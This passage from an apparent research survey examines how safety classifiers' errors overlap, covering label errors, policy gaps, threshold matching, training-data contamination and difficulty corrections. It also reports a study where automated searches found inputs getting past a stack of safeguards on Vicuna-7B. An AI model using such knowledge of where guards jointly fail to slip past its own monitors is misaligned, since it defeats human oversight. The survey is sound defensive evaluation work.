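The coefficient φ is a little below r/p, the share of a classifier's apparent misses that are label errors (here 20 out of 69, or 29%). If each classifier independently and wrongly flagged 10% of the mislabelled items, φ would be 0.23.

| True miss rate of each classifier | φ if 1% of labels are wrong | φ if 2% are wrong | φ if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
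| 5% | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Label errors distort the measured error correlation most when the classifiers are accurate. This may explain part of the finding by Kim and colleagues that accurate language models give the same wrong answers more often than weak ones, because two accurate models will both give the correct answer when the answer key is wrong, and both will be marked wrong.

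Comparing related with unrelated pairs removes only some of the bias from label errors. Suppose the classifiers in both pairs have 5% miss rates, and the true φ is 0.40 for the siblings and 0 for the unrelated pair. With 2% of labels wrong, the measured φ is 0.57 for the siblings and 0.28 for the unrelated pair, so the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.29. If the unrelated pair were more accurate than the siblings, the gap would shrink further. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms when harmful items are labeled harmless.

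Real benchmarks probably contain enough wrong labels to make guards' errors look noticeably correlated. Lenin and colleagues collected 3,107 errors made by an intermediate version of their guard and judged each against the guard's written policy. They classed 66.6% as genuine model errors, 19.4% as wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% as disagreements between the benchmark's policy and their own, with some errors counted under two causes. The audit pooled misses with false alarms, so the share for misses could differ. If 19.4% of the misses were label errors, and a second guard with the same accuracy missed the same mislabeled items, those labels alone would produce a φ of about 0.16 at the released model's miss rate of 19.5%. The true share may be lower, because developers who judge their own model's errors by their own policy have some reason to blame the benchmark.

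In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) inspected some of the errors that their small guard made on five prompt benchmarks. They concluded that a substantial share came from doubtful labels, but gave no percentage. One benchmark had marked a request for a hit man as safe, and another had marked a question about how to "wipe out the competition" as unsafe. Many of the apparent misses on the Aegis 2.0 dataset were fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", which annotators had judged after seeing the whole conversation. Almost any classifier would let such a fragment through if it saw the fragment alone. All the misses they examined on OpenAI's moderation dataset were personal accounts of accidents, injuries or past self-harm, and policies differ on whether such accounts are harmful. These examples are a concern for overlap studies because most guards would "miss" the same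 ones.

To check the labels, Hu had two models from different vendors relabel 150 items without seeing the originals. The models' verdicts agreed with the original labels at κ = 0.89 and 0.87 overall, but at only 0.68 and 0.61 on the 25 items from Aegis, where they differed from the labels on about four and five items respectively. On those 25 items, the two models agreed with each other at κ = 0.91. The Aegis labels may be poor, or the two models may be making the same mistakes.

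An audit that starts from one model's errors can't find wrong labels that the model reproduced. Which errors the raters review also affects the measured overlap. Suppose raters re-read A's and B's misses and remove one item in three as not harmful. If they review only the 60 joint misses, φ falls from 0.42 to 0.32. If they also apply the same standard to the items that only one classifier missed, φ is 0.44. Raters should therefore see a sample from all four cells of the table, without knowing any classifier's verdict. At least two people should rate each item, since even one rater may not give the same answer twice.

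### Harms outside a classifier's policy

If two guards' policies omit the same harm, that omission alone can produce a large φ. The policies of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma probably both omit profanity. Suppose 100 of 1,000 harmful items contain only profanity, which the policies of guards D and E ignore. D and E miss all 100, and each independently misses 10% of the other 900. Each then has a miss rate of 19%, they share 109 misses, and φ is 0.47. A third guard, F, covers profanity and independently misses 10% of all items, so its φ with D is 0. On the 900 items that all three policies cover, φ is 0 both for D and E and for D and F.

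Safety classifiers' policies differ widely, even within one model family. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), early Llama Guard models follow a six-category list from Meta, while later ones follow a 13-hazard list from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Harsh and colleagues list 4 categories for ShieldGemma, 14 for Llama Guard and 23 for NVIDIA's Nemotron guard. In Hu's test, ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items overall and most of those from BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 types of harm.

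The test set can also favour one policy. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its unsafe prompts from S-Eval, a public safety benchmark. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard that uses S-Eval's risk categories as its default policy. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guards, including this one, and its 8-billion-parameter version had the highest F1 on model responses and on the reasoning that precedes them. It may be a good guard, but its policy also fits these prompts unusually well.

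Before measuring overlap, the researcher needs one list of harm categories and a record of which guards cover which. Harsh and colleagues made such a list by mapping four datasets to eight safety categories and dropping the items that did not fit. This reduced HarmBench from 400 items to 103, mainly by removing cybercrime, copyright and misinformation. To record coverage, the researcher reads each guard's documentation and marks every category as covered, partly covered or not covered. The researcher can then report the overlap for items that both guards cover, items that only one covers and items that neither covers, next to the figure for all items. The figure for all items matters to an operator who needs profanity blocked, because D and E would both let it through. To find out whether a base model or label source matters, the researcher should look at the items that both guards cover.

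A category's name is only a rough guide to coverage. Harassment is one of ShieldGemma's four categories, yet in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues its 2-billion-parameter version caught only 16.5% of the harassment items. It caught 96.0% of the suicide and self-harm items, although no category has that name (its "dangerous content" category may include them). Researchers should keep low recall inside a covered category in the results, because reclassifying every weak category as out of scope would remove the shared failures they are trying to measure.

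Some guards accept a new policy as part of the prompt. *Bielik Guard* notes that Llama Guard can take each benchmark's own categories this way, and that ShieldGemma's developers sometimes used the benchmark's categories and sometimes took the highest score across ShieldGemma's own. Classifiers with a fixed set of outputs cannot take a new policy. Giving the same policy text to every guard that accepts one reduces policy differences, but the shared text is itself a form of shared ancestry. The main results should use each guard's default policy, and a second run should use the common policy.

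### Matching thresholds

Unequal thresholds can lower the measured correlation between two guards' errors even when the guards give every item the same confidence score. If one guard has a low threshold and misses 10% of harmful items, and the other has a higher threshold and misses 30%, the second guard's misses include all of the first's, but the φ between their misses is only 0.51. If both used the same threshold, φ would be 1.

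Guards' false alarm rates differ widely at their default settings. In Hu's test, the rates were 3.8% for ShieldGemma, 4.8% for Llama Guard 3, 13.1% for WildGuard and 18.7% for Aegis. The results of Harsh and colleagues imply rates from 21% to 63% across 14 guards, although their harmless items were all web text with a toxicity score of 0.5 or less, some of it probably borderline.

To match thresholds, the researcher picks a false alarm rate, say 5%, and splits one set of harmless items in half. Each classifier's threshold is the score that only 5% of the first half exceed. This method uses only the order of the scores, so it works even if a classifier is badly overconfident. The researcher then checks the resulting false alarm rates on the second half. With 1,000 items for setting the threshold, the true false alarm rate will usually be between about 4% and 6%. With 100, it could easily be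 2% or 10%.

All classifiers need to be tested on the same harmless set because false alarm rates vary so much between sets. Under one fixed rule, the guard built by Lenin and colleagues flagged none of the harmless responses in HarmBench, 4.9% in WildGuardTest and 27.0% in Aegis 2.0. They chose not to tune the rule for each benchmark, since in deployment there is no way to tell which kind of traffic an item comes from. They found that tuning it would have raised their average F1 by about three points.

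Classifiers with equal false alarm rates can still have different miss rates, because one may be better than the other. Reports of φ should therefore still include the maximum value that the two miss rates allow. φ also depends on the chosen false alarm rate. For example, if two classifiers' scores on harmful items are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, φ is 0.33 when each misses half the items, 0.25 when each misses 10% and 0.12 when each misses 1%. Reporting φ at two or three false alarm rates would show whether a difference between related and unrelated pairs depends on that choice.

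Some guards do not produce a single score. *GLiGuard* bases its verdict on a safe/unsafe output and 14 harm categories, and a flag in any category can change a "safe" output to an unsafe verdict. HaloGuard 2.0 flags a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens each score at least 0.70. The researcher must choose how to reduce such a rule to one adjustable number, for example by raising or lowering all its thresholds together, and should publish that choice.

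Other classifiers return only yes or no. For these, the researcher can:

- Move the other classifier. If the yes/no guard has a false alarm rate of 4.8% on the harmless set, the adjustable guard can match it.
- Ask for a confidence rating, or ask several times and count the answers. Hu tried both on general-purpose models. They ranked errors less well than the model's own token probabilities for all six models, so the match will be rough.
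- Use a third label, such as "controversial" or "review", which gives two possible operating points.
- Leave the verdicts as they are, if both classifiers are fixed, and report both error rates with the odds ratio. Such pairs are best compared with others that have similar rates.

### Test items that appear in the training data

A classifier that saw a test item and its label during training will probably get it right, even if it would otherwise have missed it. Suppose A learned from 300 of the 1,000 harmful items, chosen at random, and now catches all of them. A's misses fall from 100 to 70, the misses it shares with B fall from 60 to 42, and φ falls from 0.42 to 0.35. If B also learned from those 300 items, B's misses fall from 150 to 105 and φ rises to 0.44. In both cases, the joint miss rate looks 30% lower than it really is. Related classifiers are more likely to have the same training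 data, so contamination can create a gap between related and unrelated pairs with the same true overlap.

A classifier's training data can contain almost all of a public test set without its developers noticing. *Baszta* (2026) reports that the training data for a Polish safety classifier included 899 of the 900 test items in PL-Guard, a public benchmark, and 765 of its 900 adversarial items. The developers had planned to use PL-Guard as an outside test, and found the overlap only when they audited each source of their data. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that another detector, protectai-v2, had a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, and treats this as evidence of memorization.

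The simplest check for overlap is to compare the test items with each training set after removing differences in spacing and capitalization, as *Baszta* did. It discarded benchmarks with near-total overlap and dropped only the matching rows from the others. In a study of pairs, an item that appears in any classifier's training data should be removed for all of them, so that every classifier is tested on the same items. Where this would remove too much, results on the overlapping benchmarks can be reported separately, as Hu did for WildGuard and Aegis, whose training data overlaps the benchmarks of the same names.

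Text matching can't find every leak. Lenin and colleagues checked their corrective training data against all 12,347 benchmark items and also screened for near-duplicates. But they designed that data around the kinds of error an earlier version of their guard made, partly on the same benchmarks. Even if the guard never saw a test item, it may have fewer misses on these benchmarks than on other text.

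Researchers can't match test items against training data that developers don't disclose, so they need some items that have never been public. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guards' accuracy on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, which may be a sign of contamination. But the new prompts also hid harmful requests behind professional language, so they were probably harder. A fairer comparison would use new items of the same kind as the old ones and look for guards whose accuracy drops much more than the rest.

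### Labels from a model related to one classifier

If a language model labels the test set, its mistakes become part of the answer key. Suppose the labeller wrongly calls 150 of 1,000 harmful items harmless, and 60 of these are among the 100 that classifier A misses. A then misses 40 of the 850 items still labelled harmful, so its miss rate appears to be 4.7% instead of 10%. An unrelated classifier that also misses 10%, but independently of the labeller, still has a measured miss rate of 10%. It also gets a false alarm for each of the 150 mislabelled items that it correctly flags. If A has a sibling with the same blind spots, the joint misses that disappear from the test set are the ones that their shared ancestry caused.

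The labels in *TRACE* could have this problem. Wu and colleagues labeled items by majority vote of DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5, and the guards they tested included three sizes of Qwen3Guard. Two of the four models that wrote the responses were versions of Qwen3-8B. The Qwen vote can decide a label only when the other two models disagree. Wu and colleagues report no test of whether Qwen3Guard had an advantage. One could relabel the items without the Qwen vote, send the ties to people and see whether Qwen3Guard's results change.

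A classifier can also gain an advantage when its training and test data share a source. Lenin and colleagues warn that one of their test sets came from the same pipeline as their corrective training data and so favours models trained on that data. Zaratiana and colleagues trained on one part of the WildGuard dataset and tested on another. Even if the two parts share no items, a classifier that has learned the annotators' habits will reproduce some of their mistakes.

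### Checklist

- Run every classifier on the same items in its documented format. Save each verdict, confidence score and model version, because a hosted classifier can change between runs.
- Label the items that no classifier flagged as well.
- Have two people check a sample from all four cells of the table without seeing the verdicts, and give them the context that the original annotators had.
- Record which harms each policy covers, and separate the results for items inside and outside both policies.
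- Set every threshold on the same harmless items, and report the false alarm rates on a second set.
- Remove items found in any classifier's training data, and add some that have never been public.
- Keep models related to any of the classifiers out of the labelling.

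## Separating shared ancestry from items that are hard for every classifier

Even with a sound test set and matched thresholds, much of the correlation between classifiers' errors could come from items that are hard for almost any classifier, rather than from shared ancestry. Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when designers of aircraft and nuclear plants considered running several separately written programs side by side, hoping they would fail at different times. The statistics the engineers worked out apply to safety classifiers almost unchanged.

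### Joint misses from difficulty alone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled programs that separate teams write to one specification. For safety classifiers, the model starts from a population of classifiers that developers might have built. The item difficulty θ(x) is the share of this population that misses harmful item x. If a researcher picks two classifiers from the population at random, independently of each other, their expected joint miss rate follows in three steps:

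1. On a single item x, each classifier misses with probability θ(x). The two picks are independent, so both miss with probability θ(x)².
2. The joint miss rate over the whole test set is the average of θ(x)² over the items, written E[θ²].
3. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so joint = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average miss rate of a classifier in the population, so the variance is the excess over independence. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every item is equally hard. Writing μ for E[θ], the error correlation of an average pair is

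φ = Var(θ) / (μ(1−μ)).

Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmful items have θ = 0.02 and the other 100 have θ = 0.82. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10. The joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.068, nearly seven times the 0.01 expected under independence. The variance of θ is 0.0576, so φ is 0.0576 / 0.09 = 0.64. This is well above the 0.42 for A and B in the running example, although the two classifiers here share no base model, labels or training data.

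The two classifiers are independent on every single item but still correlated over the whole set. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains why. When the first classifier misses an item of unknown difficulty, the item is more likely to be a hard one, so the second classifier is more likely to miss it too. In the example, the chance that the second misses it rises from 10% to 68%.

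Errors correlate here because difficulty varies across items, not because it is high. If every item had θ = 0.5, each classifier would miss half of them and the misses would be independent. The formula describes an average over pairs, and Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may fail on entirely separate inputs even if their population has no such tendency.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) provides a useful check on Eckhardt and Lee's model, though it studied language models that estimate quantities, not classifiers. It compared repeated answers from the same model to the same question. After subtracting the average error for that question and run, the remaining errors had correlations between −0.010 and +0.032, which matches Eckhardt and Lee's assumption that errors on a single item are independent. Across questions, the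 average errors of two different models had a mean correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on extreme values. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others, but with 15 models and 105 pairs, the comparison could easily miss a modest family effect.

Differences in item difficulty alone can produce the same pattern of errors as shared ancestry. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine LLM judges had an average φ of 0.39. All nine were right on 290 items, about 29% of the set, and all nine were wrong on 51, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unrelated judges would produce such counts if the items varied enough in difficulty, and so would judges that had learned the same mistakes.

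### Different development methods

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each program to come from its own development method, such as a particular programming language or way of testing. For classifiers, a method could be a base model and a label source. Each method then has its own difficulty for every item, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and the joint miss rate of one classifier from each is

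joint = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Two classifiers built by different methods can therefore share fewer misses than independence would predict if the items that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose that families A and B each have 100 hard items (θ = 0.82) among 1,000, with θ = 0.02 on the rest. Every classifier then misses 10% on average, and two siblings always have a φ of 0.64. The overlap between unrelated classifiers depends on how many hard items the families have in common:

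| Hard items common to both families | Joint miss rate, one classifier from each | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.8% | 0.64 |
| 50 | 3.6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 0 | 0.4% | −0.07 |

A sibling pair's φ is 0.64 in every row, so it is not evidence about ancestry by itself. In the top row, the errors of any two classifiers overlap as much as those of siblings. With 50 common items, siblings' errors overlap much more than those of unrelated classifiers, because each family also has 50 hard items of its own. The effect of ancestry comes from the difference between the families' difficulty profiles. Averaged over the two families, the joint miss rate of siblings exceeds that of unrelated pairs by half the average of (θ_A − θ_B)² over items. With 50 common items, that is 3.2 percentage points.

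The null level for a sibling pair is therefore the φ it would have if its family had no weak spots of its own, which is 0.28 in that row rather than 0. Real families also differ in overall accuracy, which adds to the squared difference even without a shared weak spot, so the formula isolates the effect of ancestry only when the families' average miss rates match.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately developed programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a reference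 program. Every program was right on more than 99% of the tests, and six never failed.

In 1,255 of the tests, more than one program failed, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. The test statistic was 100.51, against a threshold of 2.33 for rejecting independence at the 99% level. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. In one case, several students checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts.

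Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there. They also considered that ordinary testing might remove one-off faults and leave the common ones. The programmers all worked from the same specification, which would count as shared ancestry for safety classifiers. Knight and Leveson doubted that the specification caused the common faults, since they had debugged it in an earlier experiment, but they did not vary it in this one.

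Littlewood and colleagues recount that separate development still helped, since systems that took a majority vote of three of the 27 programs were on average ten times as reliable as a single program, though some trios did worse than some individual programs. They also report that Littlewood and Miller estimated the correlation between the difficulty profiles of two methods. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call a rather contrived case. Negative covariance between safety classifiers is therefore possible, but an operator would need to measure it before relying on it.

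### Three corrections for difficulty

The three usual corrections all test whether two classifiers still share misses among items of similar difficulty, but each defines similar difficulty differently.

**Stratification.** The researcher sorts the items into bands of difficulty, builds a two-by-two table within each band and combines the tables. In the first example, where both classifiers come from one population with 100 hard items, the expected counts are:

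| Items | Both miss | Only the first misses | Only the second misses | Both catch | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 67.6 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 867.6 | 56 |
| 900 easy | 0.36 | 17.64 | 17.64 | 864.36 | 1 |
| 100 hard | 67.24 | 14.76 | 14.76 | 3.24 | 1 |

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio combines the bands into one figure. With a for the items that both miss, d for those that both catch, b and c for those that only one misses, and n for the size of the band, it is

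OR = Σ(ad/n) / Σ(bc/n).

Here both sums are 0.35 + 2.18, so the odds ratio falls from 56 to exactly 1. The matching significance test calculates how many joint misses to expect by chance in each band, given each classifier's miss count, then adds up the differences between the observed and expected counts. A band in which either classifier misses nothing or everything adds nothing to either sum in the odds ratio. The method assumes that the odds ratio is about the same in every band, so the researcher should also report each band's table.

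**Partial correlation.** This correction uses a difficulty score z for each item and removes the part of φ that both classifiers' correlations with z can explain:

partial φ = (φ − r₁r₂) / √((1−r₁²)(1−r₂²)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each classifier's misses with z. If z marks the 100 hard items, both correlations are 0.8, their product is 0.64, and the partial φ is 0. It needs no bands, but it removes only the part of the association that follows a straight line in z.

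**Random-intercept logistic model.** This model needs no outside difficulty score. It estimates difficulty from the misses of all the classifiers together:

logit P(classifier d misses item i) = α_d + u_i, with u_i drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The term α_d describes how often classifier d misses items overall, and u_i describes how hard item i is for all the classifiers. After fitting the model, the researcher calculates the φ that each pair of classifiers would have if they shared only item difficulty, and compares it with the observed φ. Any excess may come from shared ancestry. Because the model has a single u_i for each item, it treats the same items as hard for every classifier. A researcher with several classifiers in each of several families can add a term for each combination of item and family. The variance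 of that term measures how much classifiers in the same family share beyond the common difficulty.

Each correction depends on how accurately difficulty is measured. Suppose a researcher sorts the same 1,000 items imperfectly, putting 80 of the 100 truly hard items and 20 easy ones in the "hard" band and the rest in the "easy" band. The stratified odds ratio is then about 13 instead of 1, and the partial φ is 0.41 instead of 0. The researcher would conclude that difficulty explains 36% of the correlation, when it actually explains all of it.

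Real difficulty scores can be much worse than that. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked language models to rate the difficulty of the items they were classifying. The ratings had rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.31 with error, partly because the models rated almost everything as easy, and one put all 250 items in the lowest two levels. Adjusting for the ratings removed between 0% and 35% of the excess variation in errors, and less than 15% for four of the six models that had a comparison. Noisy scores may also partly explain why Yang's estimates for LLM judges varied so much with the measure of difficulty.

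### A measured null level

Alotaibi and Ahmed applied two of these corrections to a stack of seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with weak safety training, and also measured a null level directly. The safeguards were an 8-billion-parameter guard model, two probes on the chat model (one at an early layer and one at a middle layer), two filters that checked statistical properties of the prompt's text, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that runs several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote.

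The test used 100 harmful requests. For each request and each safeguard, an automated search looked for an input that would get past the safeguard and make the chat model give a harmful answer. Each search ran three times from different random starting points. An LLM classified each answer as harmful or not.

They distinguish three quantities that researchers often treat as one:

- **Shared vulnerability by request:** whether searches run separately against two safeguards succeed on the same requests.
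- **Joint failure on one input:** whether a single prompt gets past both safeguards. This is the quantity in the identity for the joint miss rate.
- **Failure of the assembled stack:** how often a search succeeds against all the safeguards working together.

For the first quantity, the null level came from three runs of the search against the chat model with no safeguard. The runs succeeded on similar sets of requests, with pairwise φ of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, for an average of 0.620. Since there was no safeguard to cause this agreement, it reflects that some requests are easier than others to get a harmful answer to.

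The 15 pairs that did not include the guard model had φ between 0.488 and 0.646. Alotaibi and Ahmed concluded that no pair was distinguishable from the null level. Five pairs were above 0.620, but by at most 0.026, while the three estimates of the null level spanned 0.094 and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.343 wide. Without a null level for comparison, the φ values would look like evidence of shared blind spots. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that their result does not make the safeguards independent, since a φ near 0.62 is far from zero.

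The two probes shared the most ancestry, since they read the same network and learned from the same pool of examples. They had the highest φ (0.646) and the highest partial φ (0.268). The ancestry hypothesis predicts this direction, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence for it. The early-layer probe was also largely a topic detector, better at telling two harmless collections of text apart than at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

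Difficulty explained most of the overlap. The researchers measured each request's difficulty by how often the search succeeded with no safeguard present. Adjusting for it reduced the average φ of the 15 pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to a partial φ of 0.171. The random-intercept model, fitted to all the runs, gave a φ of 0.487 from difficulty alone, or 83% of the observed figure. Its standard deviation for difficulty was 2.73 on the logit scale. About 69% of the variation in outcomes therefore lay between requests, calculated as 2.73² / (2.73² + 3.29), where 3.29 is the variance of the logistic distribution.

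The two shares may differ because they use different measures of difficulty. A request's success rate over three undefended runs can take only four values, so it is a rough measure and probably under-corrects. The random-intercept model is also fitted to the defended runs, so it would count anything that all the safeguards have in common as difficulty.

Grader errors could also have made the safeguards look alike or different. The researchers had the grader judge every answer in one run several times. They then split the judgments into two sets, whose majority verdicts had a φ of 0.926, so even two safeguards that behave identically cannot show much more agreement than that. The gap between 0.926 and the null level of 0.620 comes mostly from the randomness of the search. A human annotator called more of the disputed answers harmful than the grader had, but using the human labels lowered the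 null level only to 0.594 and left no pair above it.

The shares did not carry over to other conditions. The researchers repeated the experiment with a second search procedure on a thirtieth of the budget, and with the first procedure on Llama 2, a chat model that refuses far more readily:

| Condition | Null level (range of three estimates) | Largest excess of any pair over the null | Overlap removed by difficulty |
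|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, main search | 0.620 (0.564–0.658) | 0.026 | 71% |
| Vicuna, second search | 0.296 (0.178–0.402) | 0.030 | 48% |
| Llama 2, main search | 0.304 (0.171–0.504) | 0.211 | 34% |

On Llama 2, undefended searches succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, so φ changed a lot when the outcomes of a few requests differed between runs. After two runs, the null level was 0.504 and no pair exceeded it. The third run changed both findings, so a null level estimated from one pair of runs may reflect noise.

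The study's main weakness for measuring shared misses is that most of the safeguards did very little. Undefended searches on Vicuna succeeded 74% of the time, and five of the seven safeguards left that rate statistically unchanged. To measure joint failure on one input, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 prompts from all the searches through every safeguard. Four of the seven passed nearly all of the prompts to the chat model unaltered. The early-layer probe and one of the text filters blocked none, so the φ between them was 1.000, as was the φ between each of them and a run with no defence. Two filters that block nothing will agree perfectly whatever their ancestry, so the researchers recommend including a run with no defence in every such comparison.

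The guard model, by contrast, let through only 3% of the main search's attempts. This left little to analyse and kept its φ with the other safeguards between 0.014 and 0.110. It let through 19% of the second search's attempts, so an overlap statistic for the guard depends heavily on which search produced the inputs.

Separate tests of the safeguards also predicted the assembled stack's performance poorly. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let through 57% of attempts, whereas only 47% got past all six when each was tested separately. Knowing exactly which failures the safeguards shared would not have closed that gap, because some safeguards change what later ones receive.

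For classifiers that judge fixed items, researchers can get a null level from pairs in different families that have similar miss rates. In controlled experiments, classifiers that differ only in training seed provide another reference point. Both are estimates of how much two classifiers' errors would overlap if the ancestry under test played no part, and this overlap is almost never zero.

### Whose difficulty to correct for

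Littlewood and colleagues thought that researchers would rarely be able to estimate θ(x), because it would take many independently written programs. Safety classifiers make it much easier, since dozens are free to download and take little compute to run. But these classifiers come in families, so they are not independent draws from one population, and a difficulty score will reflect the weaknesses of the families used to compute it.

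The example with 50 common hard items shows the problem. Suppose there are many families. All of them find the same 50 items hard, and each finds 50 more hard that no other family does. Siblings then have a φ of 0.64 and unrelated pairs 0.28. The partial φ after a correction depends on which classifiers supplied the difficulty score:

| Source of the difficulty score | Partial φ, two siblings from family A | Partial φ, one classifier from A and one from another family |
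|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Other members of family A | 0 | 0 |
| Many other families | 0.48 | −0.03 |
| Classifiers that find unrelated items hard | 0.64 | 0.28 |

When the score comes from other members of family A, it marks all 100 of the items that are hard for that family. Correcting for this score leaves the siblings' errors independent within each band, so the researcher finds no effect of ancestry, although half of the hard items are hard only because of it. A pool of released guards can come close to this case if most of them have the same base model.

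The score does not remove the effect of item difficulty if it comes from classifiers too weak or too different to have trouble with the same items, such as a list of forbidden words. A researcher who looks only at the siblings would attribute the whole 0.64 to ancestry, including the part caused by the 50 items that are hard for every classifier. Comparing siblings with unrelated pairs avoids that mistake if the pairs have similar miss rates.

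A leave-family-out score is a reasonable compromise. It is an application of the reasoning above and not an established method, so a study that uses it should test it on simulated data first:

1. Sort the classifiers into families by the form of ancestry under test, such as base model.
2. For each pair, set aside every classifier from the family or families of those two.
3. For each item, calculate the miss rate within each remaining family, then average over families, so that a vendor with ten releases counts no more than a vendor with one.
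4. Use this average as the difficulty score in a stratified odds ratio or a partial correlation.
5. Compare the corrected figures for sibling pairs with those for unrelated pairs.

Excluding the pair from the difficulty score matters even when ancestry has no effect on errors. If exactly one classifier in a pool missed an item, no two members can both have missed it, so a score that includes the pair creates a negative association between their errors. Step 2 also removes one family for siblings but two for an unrelated pair, which makes the unrelated pair's score noisier. Dropping one more family at random for the siblings would even this out.

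The score also helps with wrong labels, because harmless items mislabeled as harmful fall in the top difficulty band. If both classifiers miss every item in that band, it adds nothing to the stratified odds ratio.

With few families, the difficulty score is too coarse to correct fully for item difficulty. If four outside families supply one classifier each, the score can take only five values, and an item that half of all classifiers would miss has a one-in-sixteen chance of scoring zero. If a supposedly unrelated guard learned from the same teacher model as the pair, the score will include some of the pair's weak spots and correct too much. A study can show how much this matters by reporting the sibling effect under two scores, one that leaves out the pair's own family and one that includes its other members. If the effect remains under both, the choice of score cannot explain it. If it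 remains only under the first, the result depends on how well the researcher sorted the families.

No choice of families can separate item difficulty from ancestry that every classifier shares. Most guards start from models trained on large amounts of web text, and many learn from the same few public safety datasets. If they all learned to overlook the same slang, items that use it will look intrinsically hard. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran into this limit in a study of automated grading, where two kinds of judge made correlated errors despite being built by different vendors on different base models. It lists possible causes including habits learned from similar training data, a tendency to read instructions too literally, and disagreement among the human raters, but the data were not enough to distinguish them.

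A leave-family-out correction estimates how much overlap sibling classifiers have beyond what all the tested classifiers share. An operator choosing a second guard from those on the market needs this estimate. A developer considering a guard trained on entirely new data also needs to know how much overlap comes from training that all the tested classifiers have in common, but the correction counts that overlap as item difficulty.

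## What released safety classifiers show when compared by family and vendor

As of October 2026, no study appears to have published a joint or conditional miss rate for two named guard models. Yang searched a set of guardrail papers, including Llama Guard's, for measurements of how one filter's errors relate to another's and found none. Alotaibi and Ahmed had only one guard model in their stack.

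The published evidence is less direct. Several groups report verdict agreement (κ) between released classifiers, usually to check their own labels. Yang reports error correlations, but between general-purpose LLM judges. κ rises whenever two classifiers are both right, so a high κ doesn't prove that they miss the same cases.

### Verdict agreement between guard models

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) studied whether chat models give more harmful answers when they can read retrieved documents. Five open chat models answered 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. Three guards labelled the 6,920 responses: Meta's Llama Guard 3, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma.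 Llama Guard and WildGuard agreed at κ = 0.66, and the two pairs that included ShieldGemma at 0.47 and 0.48.

These guards come from three developers and three base-model families (Llama, Mistral and Gemma), so no pair shares a base model. The gap of almost 0.2 therefore lies entirely between pairs with no known ancestry in common. Policy accounts for part of it. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit text, and it flagged very little else:

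| Share of responses flagged | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All categories | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

The first three categories contain 60 of the 346 questions. The flagging rates imply that these 60 questions produced at least a fifth of the disagreements between Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

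Two methods can also reach a κ of 0.66 without shared ancestry. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a Claude model mark whether each response matched the reference answer to the harmful question. These labels measured accuracy, not harm, yet they agreed with WildGuard at a κ of 0.67. A correct answer to a harmful question is usually harmful, and a refusal is neither harmful nor correct, so any two methods that can tell an answer from a refusal will agree on most of these items.

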